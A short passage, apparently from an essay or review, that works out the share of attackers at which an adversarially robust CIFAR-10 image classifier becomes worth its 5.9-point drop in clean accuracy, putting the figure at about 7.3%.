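The threshold was 7.1% in an example the paper reproduces from earlier work. The leading CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's review gives a similar result. It loses 5.9 points on clean images and scores 75.28% under attack, so if an undefended network gets everything wrong under attack, the threshold is 5.9 / 81.18, or about 7.3%. This assumes all attackers keep to the norm budget used in the test. If some use stickers or shadows instead, the defence gains less and the threshold rises.
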